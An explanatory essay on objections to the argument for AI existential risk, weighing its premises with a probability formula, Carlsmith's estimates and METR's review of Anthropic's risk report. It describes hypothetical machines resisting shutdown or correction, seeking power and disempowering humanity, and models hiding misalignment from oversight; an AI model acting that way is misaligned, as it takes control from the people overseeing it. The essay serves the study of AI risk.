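# Do objections to AI risk target the machine's goals or superintelligence itself?

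## What the argument for danger says

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines could become far more intelligent than people, and that such a machine might wipe out humanity or permanently take control away from it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates two routes to extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, such as someone using an AI system to design a lethal pathogen. The second, which is the one the argument about superintelligence concerns, is AI systems pursuing their own goals against human interests.

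The many people who find the argument unconvincing do not all reject the same part of it. In Oxford University Press's interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and might eliminate humanity to get them. One reader called the example "nonsensical" in a comment, arguing that no superhuman intelligence would have such a goal. The same reader found it plausible that a superhuman machine would restrain or even kill some destructive people for humanity's long-term good. This reader rejected a claim about the machine's goals but accepted that such a machine could exist and have power over life and death. Someone else might think that nobody will ever build such a machine, and have no opinion about its goals. Both could sincerely say that they do not believe in AI risk,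 but only the second person rejects the claim that superintelligence could arise and be dangerous.

### The premises

The argument has no canonical wording. With a separate line for each claim that a person could deny while accepting the others, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build a superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.
2. What the machine ultimately aims at may well conflict with what people want.
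3. In pursuing its aims, the machine would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from interfering, and this would do people great harm even if it bore them no ill will.
4. The machine would be capable enough to succeed against human opposition.

Conclusion: humanity would then face extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects.

Defenders of the argument differ a good deal in how confident they are. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence (quoted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, is much more confident. In *The Problem* (2025), its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments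 intervene soon and aggressively.

### The terms

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it was good at only one thing. Nor do companies or the scientific community. They manage things that no individual could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. A superintelligence could still lack information, make mistakes and fail. It need not be conscious or have emotions; MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* uses "smarter-than-human AI" to mean a capacity to model the world well and find ways of changing it.

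An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else the agent wants. If a man saves money and renews his passport to visit his sister, the visit is his final goal, and the savings and the passport are instrumental goals. He would lose interest in the passport if his sister moved in next door, because he would no longer need it to visit her.

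*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that agents, including machines, with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Bostrom calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. His everyday example is the tax return. Few people want to fill one in for its own sake, but people with entirely different plans for their lives do it because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with almost any plan.

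The companion idea in that paper is the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, as Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph where every point is a possible agent. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, so a very intelligent agent is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

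*Goal specification* means stating a system's goal, or training the goal into it, so that it matches what people want. A system is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with what its makers intended. These *intended goals* may not be good for everyone else. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Such a machine would not be misaligned in this sense, but most people would have reason to fear it.

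An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would include a world in which people survived but never again had a say in their own future. A disaster that killed a great many people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count as existential.

### From Good to MIRI

Most later versions of the argument start from a passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would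 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Nearly all of this passage is about capability. The machine's goals come up only in the condition at the end, and Good gives no reason there to expect the condition to fail. The paper's first sentence, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, is that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good was not warning against building one. But Good had already seen that the explosion and the machines' goals were separate matters. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

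Bostrom explained why the aim might be wrong and why a wrong aim would be so dangerous, which Good had not done. The 2012 paper contributed the two theses. The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine can be very intelligent without being well-meaning. Bostrom's arguments for it draw partly on David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate action. However, the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom noted that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice, and it does not make bad goals likely. Premise 2 therefore also depends on the difficulty of specifying goals.

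The instrumental convergence thesis is part of premise 3. It starts from the claim that an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal.

Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into one argument. The philosopher John Danaher set out the central chapter step by step on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every rival, which would let it shape the future. Its final goals could easily be nothing like human ones. It would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit. Humans are made of useful matter and need much more of it to survive. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that would kill everyone. The book compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends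 more on people than on gorillas themselves.

None of those steps is about whether anyone will build the machine. Bostrom argued elsewhere in the book that someone will, so *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the book's reasoning, shows that as a separate argument. Other summaries combine the two. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces what it calls the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. But a person can easily believe that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect without believing that it would be out of human control. This version also omits instrumental convergence as a premise.

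Some versions of the argument require less than full superintelligence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the premises of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who begins with systems that beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make plans and have some awareness of their own situation. Carlsmith does not treat a sudden leap in capability as essential. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the core argument is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and that, if their objectives were problematic, they might by default have incentives to disempower people. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so somebody could deny that premise while accepting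 everything before it.

MIRI's document is one of the plainest recent statements of the argument, and its five key points treat capability and goals separately. The first point, that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, does not depend on a machine's goals. It is based on facts about hardware and on the record of game-playing systems. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.

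Second, MIRI argues that a superintelligence would very probably be goal-oriented, meaning that it would persistently steer the world towards some long-term outcome, whether or not it had anything like human desires. MIRI regards this as almost the same thing as being able to solve problems over a long period, so it expects any system with that ability to be goal-oriented.

The third is that the goals would very probably be the wrong ones. MIRI divides the difficulty into *outer alignment*, which is choosing the right goal for the system, and *inner alignment*, which is getting a chosen goal into the system. Since developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

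Only the fourth point is about lethality, and MIRI splits it into a motive and an ability. To explain the motive, it uses the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it dislikes its opponent. On this view, a superintelligence would treat humans' resources in much the same way. To illustrate the ability, it asks the reader to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Such a nation would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, though MIRI grants that experiments and construction would slow what it could build. The fifth point is a policy proposal for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and is not part of the argument itself.

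### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known illustration of this argument is a story Bostrom told in 2003. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it ends up with the supreme goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the whole earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In the later interview with Oxford University Press, Bostrom added that the machine might have reason to eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use.

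The story illustrates premise 2 in two ways. The machine is very clever but cares only about paperclips, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis, and its programmers made a mistake in specifying its goal. The machine also resists being switched off or altered and seeks atoms to use, which illustrates instrumental convergence, premise 3. The story is no evidence for premises 1 and 4 because it assumes them: the machine already exists when the story begins and is already strong enough to get its way.

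The argument doesn't depend on paperclips. Bostrom's 2012 paper also mentions a machine that counts the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and one that calculates the digits of pi forever. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips were convenient because they carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The entry also records a dispute over whether the programmers in the story asked for paperclips or got them after asking for something else.

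Premise 3 also does not require the machine to hate anyone, and the paperclip maximizer has no such feelings. But hostility is common in popular versions of the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of premises, groups four speakers under a pattern in which machines turn on humanity, as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*.

### Arrival, bad goals and danger

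An *objection to arrival* is an argument that people will not build superintelligence, or will not build it soon. It targets premise 1. Someone who makes this objection may still agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a calamity.

An *objection to bad goals* is an argument that a superintelligence would have acceptable goals, either because great intelligence leads to good goals or because its makers would succeed in giving it the goals they intended. It targets premise 2. The reader who called the paperclip example nonsensical was making this kind of objection.

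An *objection to danger* is an argument that a superintelligence would not cause catastrophe even if it existed. It targets premise 3 or premise 4, and some versions are meant to hold even if the machine's goals were bad. One critic may think that a superintelligence would have no particular reason to seek power, or would be a tool that answers questions and pursues no goals. Another may accept that it would have a motive to seek power but doubt that it could succeed, arguing that intelligence alone is not enough to defeat armies or run factories.

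## How the target of an objection sets its force

A critic who defeats one premise of the argument lowers the risk of catastrophe, but the size of the reduction depends on the premise. A short formula makes it possible to work this out:

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × [P(B|S) × P(C|S,B) + P(G|S) × P(C|S,G)]

S means that people build a superintelligence, and C means that it causes an existential catastrophe. B means that the machine is misaligned, or has "bad goals" for short, and G means that it has the goals its makers intended. P(C|S,B) is then the probability of catastrophe given that people build a superintelligence and it has bad goals.

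The chance of catastrophe is the chance that people build a superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The formula adds up two cases for the second factor, one where the superintelligence has bad goals and one where it has the intended goals. Every superintelligence counts as one or the other, so P(B|S) and P(G|S) add up to 1.

Premise 1 of the argument corresponds to P(S), premise 2 to P(B|S), and premises 3 and 4 together to P(C|S,B). No premise corresponds to P(C|S,G), the chance of catastrophe from a machine that does what its makers intended, which might be to put them in charge of everyone else. The formula also leaves out accidents and misuse involving weaker systems.

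### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The chance of superintelligence is 0.5, and the chance that it has bad goals is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for intended goals. The chance of catastrophe is 0.5 with bad goals and 0.1 with intended goals. The total chance of catastrophe is then 0.13. The table gives the new total if a critic succeeds in changing part of the calculation.

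| What the critic achieves | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) | 0.13 |
| Halves the chance of superintelligence | 0.25 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) | 0.065 |
| Halves the chance of bad goals | 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) | 0.09 |
| Rules out bad goals entirely | 0.5 × (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) | 0.05 |
| Refutes one story that covers a twentieth of the bad-goal cases | 0.5 × (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.1) | 0.126 |

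Halving the chance of superintelligence halves the total, and would do so whatever the other numbers were, because P(S) multiplies everything else. Halving the chance of bad goals takes off less than a third. Even a critic who rules out bad goals entirely leaves a risk of 0.05, because the machines that would have had bad goals now have intended goals, and those carry some risk too. The most that an objection to bad goals can take off the total is

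P(S) × P(B|S) × [P(C|S,B) − P(C|S,G)]

which is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 here, or 0.08.

That amount shrinks if intended goals are more dangerous than the example assumes. If the chance of catastrophe with intended goals is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the total rises to 0.19, and ruling out bad goals entirely lowers it only to 0.15. Someone who thought a superintelligence equally dangerous with either kind of goal could accept every objection to the claim that it will have bad goals and be as worried as before.

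Some objections to danger affect more of the formula than others. A critic might argue that a machine with bad goals would usually have no reason to seek power. If that halves the chance of catastrophe given bad goals, the total chance falls to 0.08. Another critic might argue that no machine could defeat armies or run factories by intellect alone, which would apply whatever the machine's goals. Halving the chance of catastrophe for both kinds of goal lowers the total to 0.065, the same as halving the chance that superintelligence arrives.

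### Examples, premises and dates

The reader who called the paperclip maximizer nonsensical was attacking an example. If the reader is right only about paperclips, the risk barely changes, since making paperclips is one of a huge number of goals a badly designed machine might have. The table's figure of a twentieth is larger than the objection warrants, and the total still falls only from 0.13 to 0.126.

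Whether an objection to the paperclip example also counts against other bad goals depends on the reason behind it. If the reason is that no programmer would come close to asking for paperclips, programmers could still make plenty of other mistakes. But if the reason is that any superhuman intelligence would see that a pointless goal is not worth pursuing, it might rule out most bad goals, and then the critic has an objection to premise 2 itself.

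Critics can also show that a premise lacks support without showing that it is false. For instance, pointing out that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible gives no reason to think that the machine's goals would be good. The chance of bad goals should then return to whatever the remaining evidence supports. If that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3, the total in the example falls to 0.11. Only an argument that the goals would be good could bring the total near 0.05.

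Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control or seize it. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Critics can fairly complain that nobody has demonstrated the danger, but this doesn't justify setting its probability at zero, because nobody has demonstrated safety either.

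Objections to the arrival of superintelligence differ in whether they predict delay or prevention. P(S) has no definite value without a date. Suppose a critic shows that the obstacles to superintelligence are harder than people thought, which halves its chance of arriving by 2050 but leaves its chance of arriving by 2100 at 0.5. The risk by 2050 falls to 0.065, while the risk by 2100 stays at 0.13. The delay could still reduce the later risk indirectly by giving people extra decades for research. If that research halved the chance of bad goals, the risk by 2100 would fall to 0.09.

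### Objections that move several terms

Some objections affect more than one term. For example, a critic might argue that AI will improve slowly, with no intelligence explosion. Slow progress would make early superintelligence less likely, which lowers P(S) for any near date. It may also lower P(B|S), because developers would have more chances to find faults in their training methods, and P(C|S,B), because governments and companies would have more time to prepare defences. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the faster capabilities grow, the less time the world has to gain experience with failures and correct them.

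Several modest effects can combine into a large one. In the example, lowering the chance of superintelligence from 0.5 to 0.4, the chance of bad goals from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe with bad goals from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total chance of catastrophe to 0.076. Any one of these changes alone would leave it above 0.1.

An objection to the argument's wording can also affect either probability. Some critics say that "intelligence" has one meaning where the argument predicts superintelligence and another where it allows for any goal. If they are right, either P(S) or P(B|S) should fall, depending on which meaning one keeps.

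Terms can also move in opposite directions. If developers became convinced that they could control a superintelligence's goals, they would have more reason to build one. Halving the chance of bad goals while raising the chance of superintelligence from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the total from 0.18 to 0.126, rather than to the 0.09 that halving alone would give. A critic who lowers one term therefore has to ask whether the others would stay the same.

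### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his argument's six premises for the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The estimates concern the systems his argument starts from, which need not be full superintelligences.

| Premise | Probability | Main source of doubt | Part of the formula |
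|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | How fast AI will progress | Arrival |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work | Arrival |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing might remove or expose most of the problems | Bad goals |
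| Some systems in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures might prompt people to act | Catastrophe with bad goals |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is far short of losing control of the world | Catastrophe with bad goals |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The machines might create a good future anyway | Catastrophe with bad goals |

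Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10 per cent, without new figures for the separate premises. He never put much weight on the exact number, and low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

Carlsmith's original figures, grouped to match the formula, give 0.52 for arrival, 0.40 for bad goals and about 0.25 for catastrophe with bad goals. He gives no figure for catastrophe with intended goals because he deliberately excluded cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so his estimate covers only one of the formula's two routes to catastrophe. Such an estimate can also become outdated if the first factor changes. Someone who was now certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070, and kept Carlsmith's other figures, would get about 8 per cent.

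Some people object to the whole method of multiplying the probabilities of a long list of premises. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an online reference site, argues that this tends to make the final probability too low. People like to give middling probabilities, so with enough stages almost anything looks unlikely. Six stages with an even chance each give less than 2 per cent. A sceptic also has a motive to think of more stages, some of which may turn out to be unnecessary. In the entry's example, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. The last was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates.

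Avoiding this bias can require probabilities that look overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates, and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. A cautious forecaster might have hesitated to give either figure.

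*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) also discusses how hard it is to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. Carlsmith's fifth probability is conditional on machines having already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. In 2021 it was hard to know how much living in such a world would change one's mind. Small errors of this kind compound quickly. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points takes the overall probability from about 5 to about 12 per cent.

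Carlsmith knew of these objections when he made the estimate. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again came to about 5 per cent. He didn't think this proved much, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that a shorter list can hide necessary steps. He accepted that his total was a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because some of those could happen even if not all six premises were true.

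Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result if every stage is necessary and each probability is properly conditional on the earlier stages. The complaint is about how people choose the stages and the numbers. It gives a reason to suspect that Carlsmith's 5 per cent was too low, but it doesn't establish the right figure.

### A present case: METR's review of Anthropic

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but developers already have to judge how dangerous their current models are. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model used only inside the company. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with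 its bioweapon filters off* reported that this was up from very low in February.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its review of the assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the assessment was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, and its only source was Anthropic's internal report.

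The reassurance therefore comes mostly from the low chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. For today's models, this chance is like P(C|S,B) without the condition S. Good evidence from alignment training would instead have lowered the chance of bad goals. Strong safeguards would also have lowered the chance of catastrophe, but by stopping a model that could otherwise cause one.

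A low risk that depends on limited capabilities can rise without any change in a model's goals. Suppose a model has the invented 0.4 chance of bad goals used earlier, but is so limited that bad goals would lead to catastrophe only one time in a thousand. The risk from bad goals is then 0.0004. For a more capable successor with the same chance of bad goals but a 0.5 chance of catastrophe if it has them, the risk is 0.2, five hundred times as high. A superintelligence would by definition lack the limits that reassured METR, so the review gives no reason to think that P(C|S,B) is low.

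More capable models could also make the evidence about goals less reliable. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary on Anthropic's report, identifies the report's most important claim as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight on purpose. Several other claims depend on this one. Anthropic has not seen severe, widespread misalignment and counts that as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only while the models are bad at hiding it. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

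Evaluators already have trouble finding the limits of what AI models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but the model had solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's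 early warning threshold for automated research.

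## Objections that superintelligence will not arrive

People who say that superintelligence will not arrive may mean that it is impossible, that today's methods cannot produce it, or that AI will improve too slowly to take anyone by surprise. If superintelligence is impossible, it will never pose a risk. If only today's methods fall short, the risk returns once somebody finds better ones. Slow progress leaves the long-run risk in place but gives people more time to prepare.

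### Is such a machine possible?

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He compared the fear of superintelligence to the worry in 1945 that the first atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists could settle that question with a calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

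Cegłowski listed six beliefs that he thought Bostrom's argument required. The first two are that thinking minds exist and that brains are ordinary matter, so a thinking machine is possible in principle. The third is that minds could be much better than human ones, just as a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah even though evolution never produced one. The fourth is that computers can still become much smaller and faster. The fifth is that a machine mind would work at electronic speeds and would not need years of schooling. The sixth is that the machine would want to improve itself, whatever its goals were, and would do so repeatedly. Nearly all of these beliefs concern whether superintelligence will arrive, and none depends on the machine's final goal.

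Cegłowski accepted that minds are made of ordinary matter but objected to the later steps in the argument for superintelligence. He argued that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can keep increasing, and that children need years of contact with the world and other people before they can do much. A brain surgeon, he said, can't get better at surgery by operating on the part of the brain that is good at it. He also noted that the AI successes of the time came from feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple neural networks, with no sign of programs redesigning themselves.

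The comparisons with children and surgeons are now much less convincing. A surgeon has only one brain to experiment on, but an AI model can help train a successor, which its developers can test and discard if it is worse. They can also copy a trained model, so each copy doesn't have to learn from scratch as a child does. Cegłowski's point about definitions is harder to answer. Nobody knows how far intelligence can increase, and he said that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart.

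The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and argue that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". One of their reasons is that human ability comes from tools as well as brains, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable.

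Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because such teams, with fairly simple software, can already get nearly everything out of the available data. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander was judging people by their biology, the approach they had rejected.

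On this view, whether superintelligence is possible depends on whom the machine has to beat. It can never beat people who can use the machine itself, because they can hand in its answers as their own. But they can do that only while the machine cooperates. A machine with bad goals might refuse or mislead them, leaving them with whatever other tools they could trust. Superintelligence would still be possible if, as the psychologist Steven Pinker objects, intelligence is not one quantity, since a machine could beat the best people at each of many separate abilities.

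Other arguments that superintelligence is impossible rest on the assumption that it would have to be infallible. One reader, commenting on a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, cited Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The reader thought that people can sometimes recognise such truths where a machine cannot, so a machine that never needed human help could not exist. Even if this is right, a machine would not have to be able to settle every question to greatly exceed people in nearly all cognitive work. The reader accepted that machines might outperform people in most or all fields and make fewer mistakes, but would not call such machines superintelligent.

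### Can today's methods reach it?

Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. If one is possible, he thought it was many key innovations away. The leading AI systems are large language models, which developers first train on enormous amounts of text, and he thought making them bigger would not be nearly enough.

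Two months later, the philosopher Dan Williams collected evidence that bears on this in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He described how AI had produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is also on the list. AI systems had also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software.

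These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only rearrange what people have already written. They also count against confident predictions that progress is about to stop. Williams pointed out that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025.

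Newport's claim is about a much broader range of abilities, and mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system can make many attempts and find out which one works. There is no such check for planning a military campaign or running a company. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI, which is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. By that distinction, a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be a savant. The proof shows that AI can contribute to research of the highest difficulty, but not how much else the same methods can do.

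Newport recognised that AI companies expect their models to discover the missing innovations, but he dismissed this as a warmed-over version of an idea that futurists had been promoting since the 1960s. The age of Good's idea is not evidence against it. The idea was easy to dismiss when computers contributed little to AI research, but they now contribute substantially. Whether Newport is right therefore depends partly on what happens when AI systems work on improving AI.

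### Runaway self-improvement

A simple equation shows how much can depend on the strength of this feedback:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of the best AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the initial pace, and r determines how the pace changes as the systems improve. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the pace of improvement, which gives steady exponential growth. Doubling capability makes improvement about 2.8 times as fast if r is 1.5, but only about 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5.

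Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year. When r is 1, the solution is A = e^(0.5t), with t in years. For any other r it is

A = [1 + (1 − r) × 0.5t]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is 1.5, the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.25t, and A is 1 divided by its square. The expression reaches zero after four years, so A grows without limit as t approaches 4.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
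|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.39 | diverges |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 122 years | 14 years | 3.9 years |

No real machine becomes infinitely capable. Physical limits would slow growth before the fourth year, and the equation would stop applying. The equation also has a constant r, but in reality r might start above 1 and fall once researchers had made the easier improvements.

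The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case that growth will be much slower than Good and Bostrom expected. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI might come close to human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. In Bostrom's model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence.

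Fast growth often stops, as Thorstad illustrates with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Bostrom derived such fast growth by dividing the design effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it, which he called "recalcitrance". If the machine does the designing, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, so constant difficulty gives r = 1. Bostrom also supposed that difficulty would fall as intelligence rose, which gives r = 2. As evidence, he cited Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity roughly every two years, and advances in software. If researchers achieved those doublings with constant effort, each must have been easier, relative to its size, than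 the one before.

But Thorstad cites an economic review which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. The pattern is common. In the 1950s, drug companies got over forty new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, and in the 2000s they got less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so even a cleverer angler is left with the harder ones.

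The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would produce proportionally more intelligent machines, which corresponds roughly to r = 1. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

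### Evidence about r

Falling research productivity does not show that r is below 1. Hardware capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about three-million-fold, and an eighteenfold increase in research effort was enough to sustain that pace. If machines did the research, effort could grow along with their capability. Had semiconductor research effort also grown three-million-fold, it would have far outpaced the growing difficulty, and progress would probably have accelerated. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already allow for diminishing research productivity.

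Thorstad's argument that intelligence lags behind hardware weakens the comparison more. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

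But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad challenged defenders of the hypothesis to find a plausible measure that grew exponentially, and METR has since produced a candidate. It estimates the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. Williams reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The measure covers only certain software tasks, and spending on AI grew enormously over the same period, so the faster doubling can't be treated as a measurement of r.

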